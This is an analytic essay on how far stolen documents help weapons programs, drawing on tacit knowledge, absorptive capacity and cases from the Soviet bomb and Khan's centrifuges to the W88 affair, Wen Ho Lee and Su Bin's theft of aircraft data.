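In the second half of 1945, Yuli Khariton received Klaus Fuchs's description of a bomb that already worked. When he listed 70 people for the laboratory that would copy it, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, as MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) recount in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. The copy was not ready until 1949 because the Soviets had to wait for plutonium, but copying also took a lot of work. Soviet scientists deliberately repeated some of the American work to check for deception, and they had to do much of the rest because Fuchs's papers did not contain everything the Americans knew.

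### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century, summing it up as "we can know more than we can tell." According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Polanyi's purpose was partly political. He feared that governments would take control of science, as he thought Hitler's and Stalin's had done. If the most important knowledge belonged to the people who practiced science, officials could neither seize it nor manage it sensibly. Spies have the same difficulty acquiring such knowledge.

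Riding a bicycle is the usual example of tacit knowledge, since most people can do it and nobody learns it from a manual. In the 1930s, Ernest Lawrence's group in Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, the particle accelerator it had invented, but physicists elsewhere often failed to build one without help from someone who had worked at Berkeley. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimenters in the United States, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he wanted a cyclotron in Washington. Berkeley was not hiding anything, so secrecy cannot explain the difficulty.

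Skills can also move from people into machines. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine that does it. Sociologists call this black-boxing, and because of it, a thief may need much less skill to use the same idea twenty years later.

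### What the recipient already knows

Documents leave out tacit knowledge, and how much of that gap a recipient can fill depends on its absorptive capacity. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines this as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argues that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects.

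Cohen and Levinthal point out that firms doing their own research make better use of other people's. Besides producing results, research also trains people who can understand what others have found. The news that natural uranium would run a reactor would have been useless to a government with no reactor physicists, but Soviet physicists could use it because they had already worked on the problem.

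The argument implies that a state trying to catch up by stealing secrets will understand less of what it steals the further behind it is, even though it has more to learn.

### The case that copying is reinvention

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore. They avoided classified details and asked how designers worked. They also drew on the wartime history of Los Alamos and the records of later national programs. MacKenzie reprinted their article in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

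During the war, even excellent physicists badly underestimated the work needed to build an atomic bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering that the physicists had expected to be routine.

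This does not prove that the missing knowledge was tacit. The worst surprise at Los Alamos was that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simple type of bomb, and a spy could have reported that in a sentence. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the physicists might have lacked only written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, though they doubt it.

Nuclear weapons designers said that even the best computer models left out important physics. A prediction within 25 percent of a bomb's measured yield counted as pretty good. New designers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up.

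Many of these people opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to say that good judgment came only from tests. But those who favored a ban also thought judgment was important, as did the laboratories' computer specialists. A more serious limitation is that nearly everyone in the group had worked on compact modern warheads with little margin for error. A first bomb can be large and wasteful, so their testimony is weaker evidence of what a new nuclear state would need.

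The comparison of national programs is more directly relevant to theft. If written instructions were enough, a country that had them should have finished sooner than the country that had to work everything out for itself.

| Country | Program began | First test | Years | Personal contact with an earlier program's designers | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
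| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | Apparently not |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No | No |

Every later program took longer than the Manhattan Project, including the two that set out to copy it. The British should have found copying easiest, since more than twenty of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a working manual from memory. Fuchs, who had been memorizing the same material for the Soviets, was especially helpful. Planners had expected the whole British atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people, but by early 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The British often knew what a finished part should be like without knowing how to make it. They also changed the design, at first because they thought it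 unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that both the British and the Soviet efforts looked more like reinvention than copying.

The dates are weak evidence for this conclusion because each country also had to produce its own fissile material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit they cannot tell how long the design work alone would have taken. The growth in staff and the problems British engineers reported are better evidence because they concern the work on the bomb itself.

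Livermore's early failures show that good documents do not protect a new team from mistakes on a new design, but they do not show whether such a team could copy an old one. The laboratory opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents. It could also use fissile material that the United States already had, which makes it a cleaner test in that respect. Its first two bombs failed in 1953, and one left its test tower standing. Dennis treats the failures as a sign of missing tacit knowledge, but Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying a different nuclear fuel.

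### Easier tasks and better tools

MacKenzie and Spinardi also claim that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If nobody designed or made them for two generations, the skills would die out, and a state that wanted them again would have to redo much of the work even if it still had the documents.

The record of first tests counts against a strong version of this theory. Apart from Livermore's, every program that had tested a bomb by 1995, when MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, seems to have succeeded at the first attempt, including those whose designers had never met anyone from an earlier program. North Korea broke the pattern in 2006, when its first explosion was much weaker than planned. Still, new programs could evidently recreate the skills, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that later countries had an easier task. These countries knew that a bomb was possible and roughly which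 approaches worked, and they could draw on skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives. The Soviet Union, Britain and China all moved from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had.

Secret American research raised a similar doubt in the 1960s. In the Nth Country Experiment, Livermore asked physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the team as three young researchers picked for their ignorance. They produced a credible design, which suggests that a spy's drawings may be worth less than governments suppose. But they did not have to make the parts, which the British and Soviet programs had struggled to do.

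Later programs could also buy much of what Los Alamos had to invent. Iraq is the best test of how much this helps, because international inspectors dismantled its program after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had plenty of money, many trained scientists and a good collection of published research, and it bought specialized furnaces, presses and measuring instruments from Western companies. After about fifteen years it still had no bomb, and MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this to a shortage of skilled people.

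Iraq's troubles also included Israel's 1981 bombing of its reactor, which pushed the program toward the harder task of enriching uranium. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) judges that Iraq would most likely have succeeded in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. That fits Dennis's more modest view that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a program slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but probably does not stop it.

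### Fogbank

The United States has had to recover some of its own lost skills. Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it and dismantled the factory in the 1990s. The government then decided to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and needed more Fogbank.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, recognized in 2000 that making Fogbank would be one of the riskiest parts of refurbishing them. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the agency had lost the knowledge to make it because it had kept few records in the 1980s and almost everyone with production experience had left. In March 2007, the agency discovered problems with the final batches from its new factory. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue," but the first refurbished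 warhead was still a year late. The problems cost $69 million, including $22 million to fix production. The rest paid for developing a substitute and keeping an idle assembly plant ready.

The NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that retirements had only complicated building a new production line, and that it had since solved all the problems. But the weapons journal at Los Alamos titled its article on the subject "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained," according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*. Both accounts can be true, because people can have a recipe and still be unable to make it work.

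Another explanation is bad management. The new factory opened about a year late, and GAO noted that the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the audit showed mismanagement, not a lack of expertise. But the late opening mattered so much because it used up one of the two years the NNSA had set aside to relearn the process. Fogbank is still not a pure example of tacit knowledge, since better records in the 1980s might have prevented some of the trouble. It does show how little a complete set of files can help. A spy who had copied all of them would have had less to work with than the NNSA, which also had a surviving pilot plant and three national laboratories.

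### Khan's route from the Netherlands to Pakistan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole documents and also had a chance to learn how people used them. In May 1972, he joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company. Urenco enriches uranium for power stations in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium-235 from the rest. Khan visited Urenco's advanced plant at Almelo within a week of starting work, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005).

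A. Q. Khan's job should have limited him to material marked confidential, but the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, citing Dutch anti-nuclear activists, reports that he saw top-secret files on every aspect of enrichment. *Part 1* (2021), an archival account of the affair, says he was allowed to take documents home to translate, and his wife helped. He spent days at the enrichment site, where people saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. He also asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings. Security concerns led to his removal from centrifuge work in 1975, though officials at the time may not have thought Pakistan likely to build a bomb.

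By then Khan had offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, after India's 1974 nuclear test. He stayed in the Netherlands for another year to collect information and went home in December 1975 with stolen blueprints, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. A Dutch court later sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeals court overturned the conviction.

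Pakistan's industry was too weak to make centrifuges without foreign help, so drawings alone would not have taken Khan far. But he also knew which companies supplied the parts and equipment, and buyers posted to Pakistan's embassies built a purchasing network. This was probably as close as a spy can come to stealing a factory, because Pakistan could buy precision parts without learning the skills needed to make them.

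Pakistan still needed years, though its secrecy makes it hard to say how many. China reportedly gave it a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If so, Pakistan still lacked enough highly enriched uranium of its own, or at least wanted more, over six years after Khan's return. By the mid-1990s, outside experts widely agreed that it could build a bomb. It first tested one in 1998, two weeks after Indian tests, so the date reflects politics as much as engineering. As best we can tell, Pakistan took more than six years but fewer than twenty to become able to build a bomb.

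The Chinese design did not give Pakistan a bomb quickly either. American officials said that Pakistan took several years to master the design, even though China had already tested the weapon. One official compared it to a cookbook, which does not guarantee a cake "on the first try." Dennis thinks China's gift of drawings and uranium did little to speed up the program. That is plausible for the drawings but less so for the uranium, which Pakistan could use without learning how to make it.

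### What Libya could not buy

Libya also had help from a foreign expert and, later, Khan's technology. In the 1980s, the expert, reportedly a former employee of a German firm, began a centrifuge program at the Tajoura research center. When he finished in 1992, Libya still did not have a working centrifuge, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*, although its staff had learned something useful.

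Khan was now selling the technology abroad, and Libya became a customer. Dennis says Khan apparently promised it a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related* describes how a Swiss family working with Khan's network supplied centrifuge data and technical training. In October 2003, Western governments diverted a ship that was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. By the end of the year, Muammar Gaddafi's government had agreed to give up the program.

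Nobody can know what Libya would have done with those parts. Khan's network had also supplied Pakistan's successful program, so it is unfair to call the equipment Gaddafi traded away nuclear "junk," as some histories do, according to *They Will Laugh at Us*. Libya's greater problem was its lack of skilled people. The Washington Institute found that a lack of nuclear expertise kept Libya from making full use even of Tajoura, its main nuclear research center. Dennis adds that Gaddafi often bought advanced weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. Braut-Hegghammer describes three decades of repeated failure, and in the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics* she attributes the different outcomes of the Iraqi and Libyan programs to how capable each state was.

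Pakistan and Libya both had a foreign-trained centrifuge expert and foreign components, so these do not explain why only Pakistan succeeded. Pakistan also had a laboratory built around its expert, Khan, and enough engineers to learn from him and from their own failures. Libya tried to buy the result of that learning, and would have depended on Khan for every repair if the deal had gone through.

### When stolen documents help most

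Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that theft helps most when the thief is somewhat behind. A country as advanced as its victim learns little new, and one as far behind as Libya cannot use what it gets. The Soviet Union in 1943 was in a nearly ideal position because it had first-rate physicists who understood the problem but had not yet committed to a solution.

Documents that show which technical option works best are easier to use than documents that describe how to make something. Any competent program can act on the news that one enrichment method worked better than two others. But a drawing of a precision part may leave out most of what its makers know, and the omissions add up when many parts must work together, as in a fighter aircraft.

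It helps if the thief can also obtain people who have the missing skill or machines that embody it. Khan brought Pakistan both, because he returned home with his own expertise and knew which suppliers to buy the machines from. Even then, someone has to fund the work through its failures. Pakistan's leaders did so for years, even though they already had a stolen centrifuge design and a proven bomb design.

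## The alleged Chinese theft of US warhead designs

China was already a nuclear power when it began looking for American warhead secrets. It tested a fission bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb a little over two years later. *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads*, by the physicist Richard Garwin, calls this remarkable progress. But in the late 1970s China's warheads were still large and heavy, roughly equal to American designs of the 1950s. They needed big missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy could target. Missiles on trucks or submarines are much harder to find, but they need smaller warheads, and the United States had spent decades shrinking its own.

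In May 1999, a select committee of the US House of Representatives alleged that China had partly solved this problem by theft. Its *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999) is the nuclear chapter of what became known as the Cox Report, after the committee's chairman, Christopher Cox. The chapter alleges that China stole classified information on seven American warheads. The most important was the W88, the most advanced warhead in the American arsenal, carried on Trident submarines. China denied stealing anything.

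### The tests, the walk-in and the neutron bomb

Suspicion began with Chinese nuclear tests from 1992 to 1996, which seemed intended to develop smaller, lighter warheads. The House Select Committee argued that China could not have made this progress alone, because it had conducted only 45 tests in its history, compared with about 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union.

The low number of tests is weak evidence of theft. China's task was easier because it started later and could draw on better computers and decades of published research. Britain also stopped at 45 tests, although it had American help.

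Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who took part in exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s, gave a different account. The Chinese scientists told him that they had started work on small warheads in the 1970s and that a lack of supercomputers had delayed them until a test on 25 September 1992. They had an obvious motive to deny copying, as Soviet officials had. But The National Interest's *China Developed a Neutron Bomb That it Never Deployed. Why?* describes five Chinese tests from 1982 to 1984 related to small warheads and the neutron bomb, which supports part of their account. Representative John Spratt's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* says that American intelligence dated the loss of the W88 information to between 1984 and 1988. China was therefore probably working on small warheads before it had the W88 secrets.

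The best evidence of a theft arrived in 1995, when a Chinese official approached American diplomats, apparently in Taiwan, and offered to spy for the United States. Intelligence officers call such a volunteer a walk-in. Most of the papers he brought were worthless, but one was a secret Chinese military document from 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Had Details of U.S. Nuclear Missiles*, the document contained a chart giving the weight, size and explosive power of six American warheads. It also had freehand sketches of their reentry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere, but no blueprints. Some of the facts had already appeared in American books and magazines, but the material on the W88 included a secret feature of its design.

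The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the man. Nobody has established why China would reveal what it had stolen. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the affair last updated in 2006, describes several theories. Chinese intelligence may have wanted to make its agent look credible, to warn the United States that Chinese weapons were better than they seemed, or to set off a disruptive hunt for spies, or it may have blundered.

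Analysts normally distrust papers from an agent controlled by the other side, because the papers may be invented. In this case, they could check the document against their own country's secrets. If it contained classified facts about the W88, its writer had obtained them somehow, whatever the reason for handing it over. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) accept this reasoning in *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique from Stanford University. But analysts could not tell from the document where the leak had occurred or whether Chinese designers had used the information.

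The earlier allegation concerned the neutron bomb, a small hydrogen bomb designed to kill mainly by radiation, with less blast. One version of the American W70 warhead was a neutron bomb. The House Select Committee reported that China had stolen W70 design information from the Livermore laboratory in the late 1970s. The suspect at the laboratory lost his job, but the government lacked enough evidence to charge him. Ray (2015), in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, finds that China was interested in such a weapon by 1977 and successfully tested one on 29 September 1988. American intelligence reported that China had obtained more neutron bomb secrets in the mid-1990s. Spratt says this report rested on a single piece of intelligence whose reliability nobody had determined.

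Only one suspect in the laboratory cases confessed to passing secrets. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, admitted in 1997 that he had told Chinese weapons scientists in 1985 about using lasers to simulate nuclear explosions. The government had declassified that work in 1993, and Lee received a year in a halfway house.

### How much China took and what it built

The House Select Committee was set up to investigate American satellite launches on Chinese rockets, and its staff heard about the W88 case only in October 1998. Spratt, a Democratic member, writes that the committee relied on a few witnesses who lacked the technical background to judge the loss, and that it had no time to call senior weapons designers. The committee approved its classified report that December and released a public version in May 1999.

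In between, the intelligence agencies made their own damage assessment with help from weapons designers at the laboratories. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), a panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the assessment and agreed with it. The Stanford critique followed in December, with a nuclear chapter by Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several presidents.

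The table compares the three. Its first column draws on *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, the part of the assessment that the U.S. government made public.

| Question | U.S. Intelligence Community (April 1999) | House Select Committee (May 1999) | Johnston and colleagues (December 1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did China take? | At least basic design information on several reentry vehicles, including the W88's, and neutron bomb concepts | Classified information on seven warheads, including W88 and W70 designs | Possibly some classified facts about the W88; no public evidence for most of the rest |
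| Did it get blueprints? | Unknown | It "may have" | No evidence that it did |
| Did it build weapons from them? | More likely used the information in its own designs than copied; no new weapons deployed so far | The secrets helped it build and test small warheads, and the next generation would use them | Nobody had traced any Chinese weapon to American secrets |
| How much did it matter? | Probably sped up future weapons and helped China keep the ability to retaliate | Saved China "years of effort" but did not immediately change the strategic balance | Not a significant military concern, even in the worst case |

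The differences over blueprints are smaller than the public argument suggested. Even the House Select Committee thought China would face considerable technical challenges if it tried to deploy an exact replica of the W88. The committee's most alarming claim, in its report's overview (reproduced by the Arms Control Association), was that the stolen secrets gave China design information "on a par with our own."

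Spratt had objected to that sentence when the committee was drafting the report. He pointed out that the only confirmed losses of design information concerned the W70 and the W88. For the other warheads, China had obtained classified facts such as weight and explosive power, which are not enough to build a weapon. The W88 has several thousand parts, and even with the design, a thief would need the tacit knowledge to make them.

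Such facts can still help a designer by showing what is achievable. The damage assessment concluded that espionage had let China "focus successfully down critical paths" and avoid less promising designs. Early intelligence on reactors had helped Kurchatov in much the same way.

Garwin doubted that China would have reproduced the W88 even if it had every detail of the design. The W88's slender reentry vehicle makes it accurate enough to destroy missile silos, but imposes awkward limits on the warhead inside. China only needed to be able to hit cities in retaliation, so it would have accepted those limits for accuracy it had no use for. This is a good argument that China would not have copied the whole weapon, but it does little to show whether China borrowed ideas from it.

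Panofsky's chapter is strongest on the gaps in the public evidence, and its argument about testing is weaker. He argued that China was extremely unlikely to field new warheads without nuclear tests, which it had stopped in 1996. But China had tested the warheads in dispute before it stopped. Panofsky conceded that one of them may have used principles similar to the W88's, though he said it was thought to be larger and not remotely a copy.

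Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied to the Stanford group that almost all the important findings rested on classified evidence. That is a fair answer to critics who had seen only the public version, but it does not explain why the damage assessment, also written with access to the classified evidence, was more cautious than the committee's report.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by former senator Warren Rudman, sided with the damage assessment in June 1999. It rejected both the view that China had learned very little and the view that it had nearly duplicated the W88. The assessment looks like the most reliable of the three, because it was written by people with both access to the secret evidence and expertise in weapons design. Some of them worked for the laboratories whose security was in question, which is one reason the board's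 outside review mattered.

Jeremiah's panel wrote in the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999) that other countries had been obtaining American secrets for decades, but that American research had generally kept the United States ahead of anyone using them. The panel thought that cuts in research had made the loss of secrets more serious.

### The case against Wen Ho Lee

In 1995, the Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, began looking for the source of the W88 leak, and the FBI soon joined. They concentrated on Los Alamos, which had designed the warhead, and on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist there who worked on computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. The FBI had intercepted a call from Lee to the suspect in the neutron bomb case in 1982, and Lee had visited China in 1986 and 1988.

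The Congressional Research Service also records facts in Lee's favor. He had helped the FBI with the neutron bomb investigation after that call and passed a polygraph test in 1984. His wife, a secretary at the laboratory, had reported to the FBI on Chinese visitors for years. There was also no strong reason to look only at Los Alamos. An official told the Los Angeles Times that the W88 information also appeared in a classified booklet kept on Navy ships and at Air Force bases, and could have come from thousands of places.

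During a polygraph test in December 1998, Lee mentioned that two Chinese weapons scientists had come to his hotel room in 1988 and asked him a question about warheads. He had never reported the visit, and he said he had not answered the question. The examiners told him he had passed. The following month, the FBI's own field office questioned whether he was the main suspect. But newspapers were now reporting on the case, and Congress wanted answers. On 7 March 1999, FBI agents falsely told Lee he had failed the December test and threatened him with electrocution. Los Alamos fired him the next day.

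Investigators then found that Lee had moved a large collection of weapons codes from the laboratory's classified network to an unsecured computer and copied them onto portable tapes, seven of which were missing. In December 1999, a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information. Some counts carried a possible life sentence because they alleged that he intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country. None accused him of passing anything to China. When the judge made prosecutors name the countries Lee might have wanted to help, they listed eight places, including Australia and Switzerland. They theorized that he had feared losing his job and considered looking for work abroad.

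Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement. The case fell apart at a hearing in August 2000. An FBI agent admitted that his earlier testimony that Lee had deceived a colleague was inaccurate. John Richter, a leading weapons expert, testified that 99 percent of the downloaded information was publicly available. The defense had also discovered that the government raised the files' classification only after firing Lee.

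On 13 September 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national defense information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker sentenced him to time served, apologized for how the government had held him, and said that senior officials had "embarrassed our entire nation."

Lee had broken the rules, and he admitted copying some of the tapes. He said they were backups and that he had thrown them away, but FBI agents who searched a landfill for them reportedly could not find them. The tapes cannot account for the W88 leak, because most of the copying took place in 1993 and 1994 and the Chinese document dates from 1988.

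Several official reviews criticized the investigation. Rudman's board said the inquiry had covered only one warhead, one group of possible sources and a four-year period. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee blamed the Energy Department, the Justice Department and the FBI. A Justice Department review by the prosecutor Randy Bellows found that the Energy Department had misled the FBI, which then spent "years investigating the wrong crime."

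Senator Arlen Specter thought that the Justice Department had ample grounds to seek a surveillance warrant against Lee and should have done so. Senator Charles Grassley disagreed, calling the evidence against Lee weak. Investigators did not need a warrant to search Lee's office computer, because he had signed a waiver in 1995 that allowed it, but a counterintelligence official overlooked the waiver. The government therefore missed the copying Lee had done during the years it pursued him over a leak it could not connect to him.

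The FBI widened its search in 1999. Errors in the Chinese document reportedly led investigators to one of the organizations that assembled the weapons, possibly the Sandia laboratory, the defense company Lockheed Martin or the Navy. By October 2000, the search had shifted to the Pentagon and its contractors. The government has never publicly charged anyone with giving China the W88 secrets. The main institutional result was that Congress put the weapons laboratories under a new agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

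### China's arsenal after 1999

In 1999, China had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, each with a single warhead. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds China Pilfered U.S. Nuclear Secrets* put the American total at more than 6,000. Panofsky thought the Chinese number was unlikely to more than double within a decade. The House Select Committee expected China to deploy a new mobile missile, the DF-31, perhaps as early as 2002, with a small warhead based partly on American secrets.

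The committee was right that China would modernize. It later developed the DF-31, and *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026) describes a rapidly expanding arsenal and dismisses China's nuclear restraint as a myth. *Development of China's Nuclear Warhead Miniaturization and Its Strategic Implications* (Zhang, 2025) concludes from new Chinese sources that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than most experts had believed. This gives China a wider choice of missiles that can carry several warheads each.

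Still, the expansion is poor evidence of how much espionage helped. Small warheads made a larger mobile force possible, but China's leaders decided when to build it, and the size of an arsenal depends largely on what a government wants and will pay for. The damage assessment noted that China had long been able to put several warheads on its largest missile but had not done so. China also tested a neutron bomb in 1988, and Ray found no evidence that it ever deployed one. *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* calls this practice of matching other countries' weapons while putting off deployment a "technology reserve."

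Experts still disagree about whether any Chinese warhead is based on an American design. The National Institute for Public Policy, replying to Zhang, argues that two Chinese warheads could be versions of the W76 and the W88 adapted to Chinese needs. It bases this on public information about American weapons and data from an arms control treaty. The warheads may be similar, but designers who want a powerful warhead for a light missile face the same physical limits everywhere and may arrive at similar designs without copying. Zhang's history, *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, cannot settle the matter because it ends in 1996.

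China also had many legitimate ways to learn. The damage assessment listed conferences, publications, declassified documents, leaks to the press and contact with foreign scientists, as well as China's own research, and concluded that nobody could determine how much each had contributed. Los Alamos gave visitors a 72-page publication that included a primer on how hydrogen bombs work. The Carnegie Endowment inferred in June 1999 that how much China owed to espionage might never be known. Historians of the Soviet bomb have Khariton's admission that RDS-1 was a copy, but no Chinese designer is known to have said anything similar.

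The committee's claim that theft saved China "years of effort" is therefore plausible if it refers to some of the design work, but not if it means that China got a small warhead years sooner. If Stillman's Chinese contacts were right that they were waiting for better computers, stolen facts about the W88 would have sped up the work only by reducing the amount of calculation needed. Similarly, a stolen bomb design could not help the Soviets while they waited for plutonium. The W88 information had probably reached China by 1988, and the test that Stillman's contacts described as their breakthrough came four years later.

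## What stolen aircraft data did for China's fighters

No Chinese warhead designer is known to have admitted using American secrets. In the case of military aircraft, however, Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman with a home in Canada, pleaded guilty in a US federal court in March 2016 to helping two people in China steal military data from American companies. Most of the data concerned the C-17, a Boeing transport plane. Smaller amounts concerned the F-22 and the F-35, American stealth fighters whose shape and materials make them hard for radar to detect. The evidence for the much larger thefts of F-35 data that people usually cite comes from press reports and a leaked slide.

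### What Su Bin admitted

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* dates the scheme from October 2008 to May 2014. One accomplice broke into company networks and emailed Su lists of the files he could reach. Su, who was trained in aviation, told him which ones to take, translated some of them, and edited reports on their value. Boeing's servers in Orange County, California, held the detailed files needed to make parts of the C-17.

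Su's partners were Chinese military officers, and their reports were addressed to an intelligence department of the army's general staff, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. Su received 46 months in prison.

Because Su pleaded guilty, no trial tested the rest of the evidence. The best of it is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016), which includes sworn statements from two engineers. One had written the F-35's flight test plan, which took 59,959 hours of work and set out how many aircraft the program would use, for how many hours, and in which tests. Su had emailed a partly translated version of the plan to his accomplice. The other engineer had prepared training slides on the device that ejects missiles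 from inside an F-22, and the accomplice had sent Su photographs of them.

The total volume is much less certain. The Register's *FBI* (2014) reports that the group claimed to have taken 630,000 files (65 gigabytes) on the C-17. In a later filing, prosecutors cited a claim of 85,000. Both numbers come from the thieves, who were trying to impress their superiors and find buyers. Investigators attributed only about 220 megabytes to the F-22. Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) found no evidence that the C-17 data included anything classified.

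Prosecutors put a price on only seven C-17 manuals, which they said had cost between $1.5 million and $1.9 million to write. Su's expert, who had not seen the manuals, estimated about $742,000. Su had trouble selling the data and complained in an email, apparently about Chinese buyers, "They are too stingy!" Perhaps the aircraft companies doubted that the files would help them much, or expected to get them free from the military.

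### The larger claims about the F-35

In April 2009, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed current and former officials, reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35. AFP's *Spies breach Pentagon fighter-jet project* (2009) adds that the most sensitive data was reportedly on computers with no internet connection. The intruders encrypted the files as they removed them, so officials could not tell exactly what had been taken, according to Discover's *Hackers Infiltrate Pentagon's $300 Billion Fighter Jet Project*. A Pentagon spokesman said he was "not aware of any specific concerns."

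Better evidence appeared in January 2015, when the German magazine Der Spiegel published a secret briefing slide that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). The Diplomat's *New Snowden Documents Reveal Chinese Behind F-35 Hack* (2015) lists the F-35 material described on the slide, including radar module designs, methods of cooling engine gases, and heat maps of the aircraft's rear. An internal slide is more credible than an anonymous briefing to a newspaper because the NSA did not write it to persuade the public. China called the allegations groundless.

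The slide also gives a total of 50 terabytes. The Washington Free Beacon's account of the slide shows that this data came from many American networks and included refueling schedules and officers' personnel records. Later writers have often misused the figure. Even Gilli and Gilli, who doubt that the theft helped China much, describe the 50 terabytes in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) as data containing the designs of American stealth fighters. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the fighters alone.

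The aircraft's appearance is the weakest evidence of copying. The Washington Free Beacon reported "remarkable similarities" between photographs of the F-35 and the J-20, China's first stealth fighter. Other observers think the J-20 resembles the F-22. The J-20 has two engines, while the F-35 has one, and it has small wings near the nose, called canards, that neither American fighter has. Designers who want to reduce radar reflections have a limited choice of shapes, so some resemblance would be likely even without theft.

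The dates also rule out some of the simpler accounts of how China used the stolen data. According to The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023), the Chinese air force endorsed the J-20 proposal in 2008 and a prototype flew in 2011. Su's group exchanged the F-22 slides in April 2010 and the F-35 test plan in 2012, too late to determine the aircraft's basic shape. An F-35 theft in 2007 could have influenced that shape. The C-17 files, taken in 2010, could at most have helped with the later development of China's similar-looking Y-20 transport, which first flew in January 2013.

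### Why contractors were the way in

A government can keep a warhead design inside a few laboratories, but building a modern fighter requires sharing design data more widely. Lockheed Martin, which leads the F-35 program, divides the work among many other companies. Each needs drawings and specifications for its own part, and often for the parts that connect to it. The prosecutors in Su's case said they could not always tell which company had lost a given file, because several had worked on the same project.

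The F-22 missile launcher shows how far the data spread. In 2004, an engineer at EDO, the supplier that made the launcher, prepared slides about it with four or five colleagues for an informal training session. They filled more than 140 pages and included diagrams and measurements. By the time the engineer testified in 2016, the business had passed through three more owners. The slides were marked as proprietary and subject to export controls, but people also needed to share them for ordinary work.

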